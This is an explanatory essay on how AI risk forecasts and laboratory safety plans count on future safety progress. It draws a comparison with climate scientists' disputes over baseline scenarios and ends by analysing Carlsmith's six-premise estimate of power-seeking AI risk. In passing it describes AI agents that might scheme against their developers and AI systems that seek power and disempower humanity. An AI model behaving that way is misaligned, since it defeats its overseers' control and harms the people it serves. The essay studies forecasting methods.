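# Assumed safety progress in AI risk forecasts and laboratory safety plans

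## Baselines and assumed safety progress

Assumed safety progress is improvement in the safety of AI systems that a forecaster or planner counts on before considering any additional action. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% may have reached that figure by assuming that methods for controlling AI systems will keep improving. A company that intends to build much stronger models may assume that better safeguards will exist by the time it needs them. Both assumptions could be right, but they make the remaining work look smaller. They are also part of the description of what will happen anyway, which few readers check.

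### Capability, alignment and safety

Capability is what an AI system is able to do, regardless of what it is inclined to do. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the lack of it. How capable a system is does not determine how well aligned it is. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in the glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though they allow "alignment" to refer to the values of particular communities or of society as a whole, depending on context.

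Safety is broader than alignment. Bengio and colleagues call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. A filter that blocks requests for help with a nerve agent therefore improves safety without changing the model's alignment.

An AI risk forecast is an estimate of how likely AI is to cause some serious harm and, usually, when. Some forecasters give a single probability, such as "p(doom)", slang for the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Others write out a scenario year by year or build a model with equations. Laboratory safety plans come from the companies that develop the strongest models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of these plans are what Bengio and colleagues call Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which are protocols, typically in if-then form, that commit a developer to particular safety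 or security measures once its systems reach predefined thresholds. Forecasters and developers both have to decide how good safety techniques will be in a future with stronger models.

### What a baseline is for

A baseline is the future that analysts assume will happen without the additional action they are evaluating. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis define a baseline as the best assessment of how the world would evolve without the proposed regulation (EPA, 2024). Analysts then describe the world with the regulation in force and count the difference between the two as the regulation's effect.

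Suppose a group of factories emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and a proposed rule would cut that to 60. If emissions would otherwise have stayed at 100, the rule removes 40 tonnes. If cheaper filters would have brought them down to 70 anyway, the rule removes only 10. The rule and the final emissions are the same in both cases, and only the baseline differs. This is why EPA warns that the choice of baseline can have a "profound influence" on the results.

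A baseline can include expected changes from present conditions. An earlier edition of the guidelines, EPA (2010), says that even a "no action" baseline should allow for changes in population, the economy and technology. The White House's guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, gives a similar instruction. GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) found that both the 2003 circular and a proposed revision encourage agencies to forecast the world without the regulation, including how markets will evolve. The Trump administration rescinded the finished revision in January 2025, as *Guidance is not enough* recounts, but the two versions did not differ on this point.

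Climate researchers are more cautious about the word "forecast". The glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2014) describes baseline scenarios as "counterfactual constructions", not predictions. They show the emissions that would follow if governments made no further policy effort. When further effort is likely, a scenario without it may be a poor prediction but still the right comparison for evaluating a policy.

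A frozen baseline goes further by holding techniques at their level on a stated date, so that every later improvement is counted as something that still has to be produced. For AI, an analyst might take the training methods, tests and safeguards that existed on 1 December 2026, let capability and use keep growing, and work out the resulting risk. The baseline is meant for measurement, not as a forecast. Climate researchers used one in 2008 to argue that "no policy" scenarios already included most of the emissions cuts the world needed.

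### The accounting rule

Required safety is the level of safety needed to keep risk within a stated limit, at a given level of capability and use. The distance from today's safety to required safety is the total improvement that has to come from somewhere, and it splits in two:

total improvement required = improvement in the baseline + improvement left for deliberate action

Total safety progress (*T*) is the sum of the progress assumed in the baseline (*B*) and the work left to do (*D*), so *D* = *T* − *B*. If *T* is fixed, raising *B* lowers *D* by the same amount. A frozen baseline sets *B* to zero, so all of *T* appears as work to do.

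Suppose *T* is 100 units. If one analyst assumes that 80 units will arrive in the baseline and another assumes 50, the remaining gaps are 20 and 50 units. The two analysts may agree about how dangerous AI is and how much safety it calls for, yet differ by a factor of two and a half in how much additional effort they recommend.

Overestimating baseline progress also affects the two analysts differently. If baseline progress turns out a tenth lower than each assumed, the first analyst gets 72 units instead of 80, and the remaining work rises from 20 to 28, an increase of 40%. The second gets 45 instead of 50, and the remaining work rises by 10%. In general, the proportional error in *D* is *B*/*D* times the proportional error in *B*, so the same percentage overestimate has a larger effect when more progress was assumed.

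There is no agreed unit of AI safety, so this is bookkeeping rather than measurement. Two complications apply even to the bookkeeping.

First, *T* rises as models become stronger and more widely used, because keeping risk within the same limit then requires more safety. If growth in capability adds 20 units to *B* and 30 to *T*, the remaining work grows by 10, even though the models are visibly better behaved than before. Someone who shows that safety improves with capability therefore still needs to establish whether it improves as fast as *T*.

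A baseline can also include deliberate work. By-product progress is safety improvement that comes with greater capability, without any work aimed at safety. Deliberate progress is safety improvement that happens because someone chose to work on it, fund it or require it. *B* can contain both kinds because it includes whatever people are already doing, and *D* is only the deliberate progress needed beyond *B*. An analyst asking whether the world needs a new law can reasonably include the output of existing safety teams in the baseline, but one asking whether a company could safely halve its safety team cannot, because the question is about that output.

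### Four meanings of "by default"

People who expect *B* to be large often say that safety, or alignment, will improve "by default". The phrase covers at least four different claims about where the improvement comes from.

In its purest form, the assumption is that safety is a by-product of capability. *Alignment By Default*, a blog post, considers whether aligned AI would result if deep learning kept improving with more data and computing power, while researchers tried out architectures and kept whatever seemed to work. That depends on whether a sufficiently powerful system, learning without labelled examples, would learn human values in the process. The post puts the chance of success at about 10%, and adds that this may still be a better bet than many elaborate alignment proposals. Some writers are now far more confident. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, agarriga takes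 research on large language models as evidence that alignment by default is basically happening already.

A different claim is that firms will work on safety because customers want reliable products and will pay for them. This incentive is strongest for faults that customers can see, such as an assistant deleting their files, and weaker for faults that stay hidden until much later or hurt someone other than the customer.

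The speaker may instead mean that existing safety teams will keep producing improvements at roughly the same pace as before. This is an extrapolation from past progress, and it holds only as long as someone keeps funding the teams and acting on their findings.

The remaining claim is that AI systems will produce the progress themselves. Alignment research done mostly by AI systems is usually called automated alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sketches how such a programme would run. Many copies of one generation of AI agent work with human researchers to align the next generation. They then estimate the probability that the new agent is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps align its own successor. The hope is that if each step up in capability is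 small, the current agents will be able to do the research needed for that step.

By-product progress is the only kind that happens without anyone working on safety. Someone can stop each of the other kinds, whether by cutting a budget, selling to customers who care more about speed, or assigning the AI researchers to capability work instead.

The online essay *Different senses of alignment by default* divides the same subject differently, into five positions ordered from most to least optimistic. It attributes most of them to people or organisations, often with a qualifier such as "appears to" or "probably".

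| Position | What its holders expect | What they would add | Holders the essay names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong alignment by default | Advanced intelligence brings aligned behaviour with it | Almost nothing specific to alignment | Steven Pinker, Jonathan Barlow |
| Semi-weak | Ordinary market incentives keep dangerously misaligned systems from release | Light transparency rules, or not even those | Dean Ball, Yann LeCun |
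| Weak | Markets suffice once normal staff concern, social norms and default policy responses join them | Moderate rules that build on existing ones | None |
| Tractable | Default effort falls short, but a feasible special effort would succeed | Research funding, proactive regulation, liability reform | Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work |
| Intractable | Alignment work will probably not succeed in time | Sharp limits on capability itself | Many researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; PauseAI and Stop AI, two protest movements |

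Under the accounting rule, *B* is at least as large as *T* on each of the first three positions. On the tractable position, *B* is smaller than *T*, but people could make up the difference. Those who think alignment is intractable believe *D* is out of reach, so they want to lower *T* by holding back capability. The essay gives the tractable position a little under 50% and the weak one "substantial credence", so even one well-informed person can be quite unsure how much to include in the baseline.

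The table orders positions by how much extra effort they call for, while the four meanings differ in who does the work, so the two schemes only partly match. The by-product claim corresponds to the strong position, although the strong position is bolder than anything in *Alignment By Default*. The claim about customers is the semi-weak position. The weak position covers existing safety teams, along with social norms and government policy. Automated alignment research has no row. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* traces its version to plans by Jan Leike in 2022 and by Joe Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer in 2025, who come closest to being named holders of this view. But proposing a plan is different from predicting that someone will carry it out, and these proposals could as easily count as the special effort that the tractable position calls for.

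The weak position is dangerous because its baseline already includes a policy response. A forecaster might give a low probability of catastrophe because they expect governments to pass sensible laws. A legislator who reads the low number might then conclude that no law is necessary and vote against one, undermining part of the basis for the estimate. *Different senses of alignment by default* attributes much of the probability behind low p(doom) estimates to some form of alignment by default. It also mentions an analyst, Liron Shapira, who avoids this problem by stating that his estimate assumes no special policy response.

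### When an assumption is hidden

An assumption about safety progress is hidden when its author leaves it unstated, or states it without a rate, a cause or a test. A rate, such as "the share of long tasks in which a model takes a forbidden action halves every year", gives the reader a value for *B*. The cause is what is supposed to produce the improvement, and knowing it lets the reader judge whether the improvement would survive a change of budget or management. A test is an observation that would show the assumption to be wrong while there is still time to act on it. For example, the forecaster might commit to revising the forecast if the share has not fallen by a quarter within six months. EPA expects analysts to supply the equivalent of a rate and a cause by stating how and why variables change over time, and to explain their assumptions clearly enough for others to replicate the baseline.

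Openly stating an assumption about safety progress is not enough to meet this standard. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of how AI might advance beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) assume that safety and alignment "will be" solved to a sufficient degree. They call this a working assumption that is "by no means a given" and warn readers against underestimating the problem. For computing power, they estimate that computation per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, investment about 2.5 times and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times. They multiply these rates and round down to a tenfold annual increase in effective computing power. However, they give no rate or cause for safety progress, and no way to test the assumption.

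The phrase "solved to a sufficient degree" also doesn't give a value for *B*. It means only that *B* and *D* will together reach *T*, without specifying how much of that progress will take deliberate work. Genewein and colleagues list "Will superhuman AIs be easier or harder to align?" among their open research questions, so they treat even the direction of the by-product effect as unknown.

Assuming safety progress is a reasonable way to limit the scope of a study of technological pathways, but it would make the study's trajectory a problematic baseline for a risk forecast. The trajectory itself partly depends on this assumption. Genewein and colleagues note that unsafe systems are hard to use in automated research, so alignment problems could slow capability progress.

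### Assuming too little

It is still reasonable to assume some progress. EPA wants a baseline to reflect likely outcomes, including the pace and direction of technological change, and specifically rules out basing it on an outlier. An analyst who holds safety techniques fixed at their 2026 level and presents the result as a prediction for 2035 has chosen an outlier. That makes *B* too small and *D* too large, and the analyst may recommend paying for improvements that would have happened anyway.

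*Different senses of alignment by default* notes that, on the strong view of alignment by default, special alignment measures might do net harm and not just waste money. They could draw resources away from other problems and delay technical solutions to other AI risks. The essay also raises the concern that policies designed for a world where alignment is intractable could backfire if alignment is tractable.

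A frozen baseline is still worth calculating, as long as nobody mistakes it for a forecast. An analyst can estimate the effort remaining to meet the same requirement twice, once assuming that safety techniques stay as they are and once using a best guess about how they will improve. The difference between the two estimates is the assumed safety progress, and readers can then ask the analyst what will produce it.

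## The climate dispute over assumed decarbonization

Climate researchers have argued since 2008 about how much progress a baseline scenario should assume. In *Dangerous assumptions*, a commentary published in *Nature* that April, Pielke, Wigley and Green (2008) argued that the IPCC had seriously underestimated how much new technology the world would need to stabilize atmospheric carbon dioxide. They said that most of the necessary emissions cuts were already built into scenarios that supposedly contained no climate policy. They were right about the size of the assumption, but it has been much harder to settle whether it was too optimistic, and the best-known scenario of the following decade was too pessimistic.

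### Four drivers and a frozen baseline

The IPCC breaks carbon dioxide emissions into four drivers, using an equation that economists call the Kaya identity:

emissions = population × GDP per person × energy per unit of GDP × emissions per unit of energy

The equation is true by definition, because everything on the right cancels out except emissions. Gilligan explains in *Dangerous Assumptions Revisited* that it is still useful, because no decent government would cut emissions by keeping people poor or controlling how many children they have, so climate policy has to work on the last two terms. These are energy per unit of GDP, called energy intensity, and emissions per unit of energy, called carbon intensity. Pielke, Wigley and Green count a fall in either as decarbonization.

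In the scenarios without climate policy that IPCC (2007) reviewed, energy intensity fell by an average of 1% a year over the 21st century and carbon intensity by 0.4%. Together, these declines reduce emissions per unit of GDP by about three-quarters over 100 years.

To measure how much the scenarios relied on this progress, Pielke, Wigley and Green let population and income grow as the scenario writers had projected but froze technology at its 1990 level. Nobody expected technology to stay at that level until 2100. In UCAR's *Emission reduction assumptions for carbon dioxide overly optimistic, study says* (2008), a press release from the consortium that runs Wigley's research centre, Green said that freezing technology reveals the full scope of the challenge.

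They then compared three totals for carbon emitted up to 2100: the frozen baseline, the IPCC's reference scenarios (those without climate policy), and the amount compatible with holding carbon dioxide at about 500 parts per million, against roughly 390 at the time. For the median reference scenario, reaching the target from the frozen baseline meant avoiding 2,011 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon. Spontaneous change accounted for 77% of that, and explicit climate policy had to supply the remaining 23%. Across all the scenarios and averages they examined, the spontaneous share ranged from 57% to 96%.

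The IPCC had disclosed all of this. IPCC (2007) includes its own frozen-technology comparison, and its medians give almost exactly the same answer. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the figures convert as follows.

| Median cumulative emissions to 2100 | Billion tonnes of CO2 | Billion tonnes of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and economic structure frozen | 10,400 | 2,836 |
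| Reference scenarios, no climate policy | 4,730 | 1,290 |
| Scenarios with climate policy | 3,010 | 821 |

The total drop is about 2,015 gigatonnes of carbon, 77% of it from the first step. These figures are based on medians of large, mixed groups (83 reference scenarios and 211 with policies of varying strictness), so the total is not precise to four digits. The chapter also warns that any climate policy has to go beyond the reductions already in the baselines. Pielke, Wigley and Green objected that these built-in reductions were missing from the Summary for Policymakers, the part of the report that ministers and their staff are most likely to read.

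In the same chapter, most of the assumed progress comes from using energy more efficiently and shifting towards less energy-intensive industries. Letting energy intensity improve while carbon intensity stays frozen removes between 40% and 50% of the frozen total. Letting carbon intensity improve as well, through cleaner energy, removes roughly another 13% to 20%.

### What a shortfall would mean

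Spontaneous cuts are assumed to make up 77 per cent of the 2,011 gigatonnes, or about 1,548, which leaves about 463 to be cut through policy. If the spontaneous cuts are only half as large as assumed, they total 774 gigatonnes, and meeting the same target requires policy cuts of 1,237 gigatonnes, 2.7 times as much as before.

As the accounting rule implies, a shortfall in spontaneous cuts raises policy's share most where the baseline assumes the most progress. In the scenario with the lowest spontaneous share, 57%, the same halving raises policy's share from 43% to about 72%, a factor of 1.7. In the scenario with the highest spontaneous share, it raises policy's share from 4% to 52%, a factor of 13. Errors in the other direction also have a large effect. If the median scenario's spontaneous cuts turned out a tenth larger than assumed, policy would have to cut about 308 gigatonnes instead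 of 463.

Baselines that assume no climate policy can also differ widely. IPCC (2007) also compares two reference scenarios with similar demand for energy services but different assumptions about which technologies become available. One emits 1,038 gigatonnes of carbon between 1990 and 2100, and the other emits 2,128. The difference, which comes from the technology assumptions, is more than twice the emissions reduction that the median scenario left to policy.

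Pielke, Wigley and Green had reasons to expect a shortfall. The reference scenarios dated from 2000, and in 2003 the IPCC had decided against commissioning a comprehensive new set for its 2007 report. Energy intensity fell between 2000 and 2010 in every scenario, and carbon intensity fell in most, but both actually rose between 2000 and 2005. One analysis put the growth of China's emissions at 11% to 13% a year for the decade, while the scenarios assumed 2.6% to 4.8% for Asia. Pielke, Wigley and Green expected similar industrialization to spread across south Asia and eventually Africa, and to continue until well after 2050. They wanted governments to pay for innovation directly instead of waiting for it to happen.

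The subtraction in "Dangerous Assumptions" is sound, and the IPCC's own chapter confirms it. The paper's forecast is much weaker because it uses five years of data from the middle of an extraordinary boom to predict the next half-century.

### The replies of 2008

Two of the replies that *Nature* printed in May 2008 agreed with much of the commentary. *Energy assumptions were reasonable at the time, but not now* (2008) opens by granting that the commentary was correct, although its title defends the scenarios' writers. *Long-range energy forecasts are no more than fairy tales* (2008) largely agrees with the commentary's overall conclusion.

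It is harder to judge whether the assumed rates were too optimistic. Pielke, Wigley and Green wrote that energy intensity fell by more than 1% a year in most of the scenarios, which they thought might be neither realistic nor achievable, and that actual energy intensity had recently been rising. In 90% of the scenarios the IPCC reviewed, it falls by between 0.5% and 1.9% a year, which the IPCC called fairly consistent with past variation. That range is very wide over a century, since a 0.5% annual decline would reduce energy use per unit of GDP to about 61% of its starting level, and a 1.9% decline would reduce it to about 15%.

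Whether an assumed decline in energy intensity looks realistic depends partly on the period used for comparison. According to CATF (2015), a fact sheet on energy intensity, the world average fell by 1.3% a year from 1980 to 2000 and more slowly afterwards. An assumed decline of 1% a year therefore looks cautious compared with those two decades, but far too hopeful compared with 2000 to 2005, when energy intensity rose.

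The choice of exchange rate also matters. Pielke, Wigley and Green added up the world's GDP at market exchange rates. The alternative, purchasing power parity, adjusts for the fact that a dollar buys more in a poor country, and so gives more weight to countries such as China and India. Peters (2018), in *Have improvements in carbon intensity stopped?*, plots carbon dioxide per unit of world GDP both ways. The two lines fall together until 2000, after which the line at market exchange rates levels off and the other keeps falling. The choice affects each country's weight in the world total, not its own trend. Either measure is legitimate, but using one for the scenario and the other for the observations creates a false discrepancy.

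So the IPCC could call its range consistent with history while its critics, also citing accurate figures, found the world moving the other way.

#### Policies under other names

Joe Romm, who had helped run the US Department of Energy's clean-energy office in the 1990s, attacked the commentary. In Grist's *A decarbonization story part 1*, he complained about the word "decarbonization", which the IPCC uses only for declines in carbon intensity. The IPCC estimated in its 2000 scenario report that carbon intensity had fallen by 0.3% a year over two centuries. In the median scenario, it kept falling by about 0.4% a year, which Romm thought quite reasonable.

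Romm's definition was reasonable, but it left out energy intensity, which accounted for most of the built-in cuts. The same confusion affected Pielke's exchange with David Roberts, another *Grist* writer, who had claimed that the trend towards efficiency went back centuries. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Misinformation from Grist*, Pielke answered with energy data for 1890 to 1970 and argued that the world economy had carbonized for a long period before the decline began in the second half of the 20th century. Energy per unit of GDP can rise for decades while the carbon in each unit of energy falls, so his data and the IPCC's 0.3% don't contradict each other.

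Romm makes his better argument in Grist's *A decarbonization story part 2*. The IPCC's instructions barred the scenario writers from including new climate policies, but not policies adopted for other reasons. In scenario B1, governments respond to environmental damage with incentives for cleaner technology, more research funding, compact cities and tight controls on suburban development. These measures produce a great deal of decarbonization, though none of it is officially attributed to climate policy. Romm concluded that "spontaneous" was the wrong word for changes that took this much government effort.

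B1 is an unusually green scenario, and Romm did not show that the others depended on policy to the same degree. But where a scenario does depend on policy, a government that cut its research budget or weakened its building codes because it expected 77% of the emissions reductions to happen anyway would lose part of that 77%. Pielke noticed that Romm had already accepted something close to this. Breakthrough Institute's *What is Joe Romm Complaining About?* quotes an earlier passage in which Romm wrote that many of the economic models used by the IPCC include rates of improvement that are very unlikely without strong government action.

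The real disagreement between Romm and Pielke, Wigley and Green was over which action to take. Pielke, Wigley and Green wanted policy to stimulate new technology. Romm wanted a price on carbon and faster deployment of existing technology. He pointed out that a century of inventions, from nuclear power to solar cells, had barely changed the long-run decline in carbon intensity.

In 2008, the most obvious defect was that everyone was arguing over eight-year-old projections, which regular revision of the scenarios would have fixed. But each time analysts update a baseline, whatever policy has achieved since the previous version becomes part of the starting point, making it harder to see that this progress took effort.

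### What later data showed

The next generation of scenarios used "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs. Samantha Stevenson and Pielke repeated the 2008 exercise on the no-policy baselines behind the RCPs, comparing those baselines with what had happened from 2000 to 2008. According to Gilligan, they again found that the baselines assumed far more spontaneous decarbonization than had occurred.

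Ten years after the original commentary, Gilligan objected to the choice of years in both studies. World energy and carbon intensity had declined steadily from 1980 to 2000, then rose sharply from about 2002, when China's economy was growing very fast using coal power and inefficient factories. China's intensities began to fall again around 2007, and the world's fell with them. A comparison from 2000 to 2005 or 2008 therefore captures the rise without the recovery that followed.

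Gilligan instead used 2005 to 2016, which also matched the opening years of the newer scenarios. Over that period the world decarbonized by 1.2% a year, counting both intensities. The rate was 0.8% in the no-policy reference case from GCAM, an energy and economy model. Even in RCP4.5, a pathway with active climate policy, it was only 1.2% over the first 15 years. The gap between assumed and actual decarbonization, which had looked alarming in 2008, had closed and slightly reversed.

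This undermines the claim that the world was failing to decarbonize, but it doesn't vindicate the scenarios of 2000, which Gilligan did not retest. It also doesn't cleanly measure spontaneous progress, because several governments were subsidizing renewable energy during the period, which Gilligan describes as one without major climate policies. Some of the 1.2% was deliberate, and the data don't show how much.

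The total also hid two errors that partly cancelled out. Carbon intensity fell much faster than in the reference case, while energy intensity fell much more slowly. An analyst who checked only the combined rate would have overestimated how well the modellers understood energy efficiency.

Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) made a broader comparison in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, using all four Kaya drivers and two large databases of baseline scenarios. For each driver they subtracted the observed annual growth rate for 2005–2017 from the rate projected for 2005–2020. Emissions grew more slowly than in 83% of the baselines from the IPCC's fifth assessment report and 73% of the newer set prepared for the sixth.

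This appears to be the reverse of the 2008 complaint, though Pielke co-wrote both papers. In 2008 the worry was that emissions would exceed the scenarios because technology would improve less than assumed. Instead, emissions were lower than in the scenarios, mainly because people's incomes grew more slowly than modellers had projected. Projections of global energy intensity were about right, and carbon intensity was slightly better than projected in most regions. Burgess and colleagues therefore disagree with Gilligan about energy intensity. Their result deserves more weight because they tested whole databases, while Gilligan relied on simulations from one model, and because they matched the measure of GDP to each database.

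Under the accounting rule, slower economic growth reduces the total improvement required, because a smaller economy with frozen technology emits less. The modellers had overestimated that total, which is a different mistake from misjudging how much of the improvement would happen without climate policy. Low emissions alone therefore don't show whether the assumption about technology was correct.

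### RCP8.5 and the opposite error

RCP8.5, the scenario with the highest emissions among the RCPs, became the most famous of them. It is named for the extra heating from human activity in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. In it, carbon dioxide emissions triple by the end of the century and coal use grows fivefold. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster place it at around the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available when researchers selected it. It was meant to represent a bad case, but many people who used it took it for business as usual, the path the world would follow if governments did nothing more.

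Several things encouraged the misreading. Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* explains that the modellers had intended to provide matching accounts of population, income and technology, but these were not ready in time for the IPCC's fifth assessment, so researchers had no consistent way to examine how likely each pathway was. The four pathways were also far apart. Burgess and colleagues note that RCP8.5 was the closest of the four to the *median* baseline in that assessment, so anyone who had to choose one to represent "no policy" had some reason to choose it. Major reports also tended to pair a very high pathway with a very low one. The IPCC's 2019 report on the oceans concentrated on RCP8.5 and RCP2.6, which encouraged readers to treat the difference between them as the benefit of climate policy.

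Assuming too little progress is a mistake. If the baseline is much worse than anything likely to happen, every policy looks more effective than it is, and a world that merely avoids the worst case appears to have achieved a lot.

In April 2026 the researchers who design these scenarios lowered the top of the range. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the emissions pathways for the next round of coordinated climate modelling in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judged that the high emission levels of the previous round, whose top scenario was the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends. They also called plausibility a subjective judgment and declined to assign probabilities to any scenario. Utrecht University's *New global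 emission scenarios* adds that emissions had largely been following a middle-of-the-road path and that the contribution of climate policy is still limited.

#### Why 0.7°C and not 1.7°C

The dispute began with the word "become", which implies that the world was once heading for RCP8.5. If it was, policy and cheap technology deserve credit for the entire difference in warming between RCP8.5 and the present course. The new medium scenario, which roughly matches current policies, reaches about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and RCP8.5 reaches 1.7°C more.

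Hausfather, Peters and Forster reject that comparison because RCP8.5 was never the baseline. They instead used all the no-policy scenarios in the database for the IPCC's sixth assessment, which average about 3.5°C of warming. Policy and technology have plausibly avoided the 0.7°C between that average and 2.8°C. The other 1.0°C is the difference between the extreme RCP8.5 scenario and the no-policy average, so avoiding it required no action.

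Hausfather and colleagues acknowledge that the counterfactual is unknowable, and that the world might have been heading anywhere in the baseline range or outside it. Two outside estimates suggest their figure is not far off. Before the Paris climate agreement, the International Energy Agency expected 3.5°C of warming under its baseline, and Climate Action Tracker, a group that assesses national policies, expected 3.6°C. Climate Action Tracker's estimate for existing policies has since fallen by about 1°C, to 2.6°C. Hausfather and colleagues add that their own figure may be slightly low. Many of the scenarios in the database date from after 2011 and already include some of the fall in clean-energy costs, so revising the baseline has again hidden some of a decade's progress.

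#### Why Pielke gives policy less credit

In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, Pielke argues that RCP8.5 was already implausible when it appeared. He gives the analogy of a father who sees his son grow a foot between the ages of 12 and 16, projects a height of nine feet by 28, and then credits a balanced diet when the boy stops at six foot two. Pielke judges a scenario by whether it fits the theory and evidence available when it is constructed, and considers later events irrelevant.

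He thinks RCP8.5 failed that test in three ways. It required an enormous expansion of coal, extrapolated from China's boom in the 2000s, and the model behind it put no geological limit on supply. It required factories to replace oil by turning coal into liquid fuel on a large scale. And to leave room for all that coal, it required solar prices to fall much more slowly than they had in the past. Van Vuuren's group cite cheap renewables as a reason the scenario became implausible. Pielke replies that this gets causation backwards, since falling solar costs continued a fifty-year trend that any sensible baseline would have included.

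Hausfather and colleagues respond that technology is "not exogenous", meaning that it does not arrive from outside the system that policy acts on. The solar trend was fifty years old, but governments had supported it for much of that time. Bell Labs developed early solar cells in the 1950s, the US Department of Energy funded further work in the 1970s, subsidies in Germany and Japan paid for large-scale deployment in the 1990s and 2000s, and Chinese investment then helped push costs down dramatically.

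Both accounts of solar can be correct because they address different questions. To measure what policies adopted after 2011 achieved, an analyst should include the existing cost trend in the baseline, as Pielke does, and credit the policies only with the acceleration. That baseline is unsuitable for judging whether governments could have stayed out of energy altogether, because governments helped create the trend.

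The two sides are closer on RCP8.5 than their titles suggest. Hausfather and colleagues concede that a tripling of emissions may never have been very plausible, even in 2011, but maintain that a doubling was possible and that avoiding it is real progress. Pielke's case against RCP8.5 refutes the claim of 1.7°C but not the 0.7°C figure, which doesn't use RCP8.5 as its baseline. He also argues that the same theory of a "return to coal" underlies the whole family of scenarios, which would make their average too high as well and the true credit smaller than 0.7°C. Nobody has yet produced the corrected average, so 0.7°C is best read as a central estimate with an argument on each side of it.

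In 2008 Pielke criticized the IPCC for scenarios with too much spontaneous improvement in technology, and in 2026 he criticized a scenario for having too little. These criticisms are consistent, because scenario writers can make either mistake. In RCP8.5 they took a few years of Chinese coal growth as a long-run trend, much as Pielke and his co-authors had done in 2008.

### Four checks for a baseline

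The dispute suggests four checks for any forecast or plan that counts on future progress. They apply only partly to AI, because safety has no standard unit of measurement like the tonne of carbon dioxide.

An analyst who freezes a baseline has to say exactly what stays frozen. Pielke, Wigley and Green froze technology, which shows the total improvement needed. Hausfather (2026) explains in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that the designers of the new climate scenarios have dropped no-policy baselines, and that the medium scenario freezes policies at their 2025 level while technology and the economy keep changing. That shows what happens if governments make no new decisions. A reader who confuses the two baselines will either credit governments with progress that was coming anyway or overlook what existing policies already contribute.

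The historical rate can depend on the period chosen, so an analyst should calculate it over several periods, using the same units for the projection and the observations, and check whether the conclusion holds. When Burgess and colleagues left out the financial crisis years of 2008 and 2009, the error in projected income growth almost vanished for rich countries, so the recession explained most of the shortfall there. The error hardly changed in most other regions, where the modellers had been too optimistic about ordinary years as well. A single average would have hidden this difference. If the record is too short to compare periods, the analyst should give a range of rates.

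Whether a past trend will continue depends on what caused it. Gilligan attributes much of the faster decarbonization after 2005 to fracking, which made natural gas cheap and led power companies to burn it instead of coal. A country can make that switch only once. After it has replaced its coal plants with gas, further progress requires a replacement for gas, and the historical rate is not evidence that one will become available.

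It helps to check for error in both directions, because people tend to look for the mistake they already suspect. The previous climate scenarios were too pessimistic about a world that did little to cut emissions and too optimistic about how soon deep cuts would come, so the 2026 set had to correct both ends of the range. The new high scenario emits about half as much carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100 as its predecessor did. The most ambitious of the old scenarios had emissions falling rapidly from 2020, which did not happen. Its replacement emits about 310 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2100, compared with about 110 billion in the old one, and warming now passes 1.5°C before coming back down.

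## Finding assumed safety progress in AI risk forecasts

Few AI risk forecasts list safety progress among their inputs. It usually sits inside some other number, such as the chance that aligned systems will be hard to build, or inside the wording of a survey question. A reader can look for it by asking four things:

1. What is the forecast about? It should name an event, a date and any conditions.
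2. What does the forecaster expect laboratories and governments to do in the meantime, and does the forecast count on it or set it aside?
3. Which number or step in the reasoning would change if safety techniques turned out worse than expected?
4. Does that number depend on when powerful systems arrive, or is it the same for 2030 and 2060?

The wording of a forecasting question can change the answer more than any disagreement about AI. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, published a survey on the odds of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when the institute asked for a percentage, but roughly one in 15 million when it asked for odds of "1 in X". Views about safety research can't explain this 750,000-fold difference.

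### Carlsmith's six premises

A forecast is easiest to analyze when its author shows the arithmetic. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power against human wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, it defines such a catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Its argument concerns "APS" systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would involve.

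Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. He multiplied these probabilities to get his overall estimate of the risk.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in misaligned ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
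| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Most of the assumed safety progress is in premise 3. Carlsmith expected full alignment to be very difficult with methods like those of 2021, but wrote that "50 years is a long time to make progress in this respect". He also thought that removing most tendencies to seek power might not be "that hard" by the time anyone could build an APS system. His 40% is therefore a judgement about the techniques of some future year. He gives reasons for hope, such as the possibility that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, but doesn't estimate how fast techniques will improve.

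Suppose a more pessimistic analyst agrees with Carlsmith about everything else but expects safety techniques not to improve, and so puts premise 3 at 80% instead of 40%. The final estimate doubles, from 5.1% to 10.3%. Doubling any factor would double the product, but premise 3 is the one where two people can agree about how dangerous today's methods are and still give very different numbers, because one of them expects decades of research to improve those methods.

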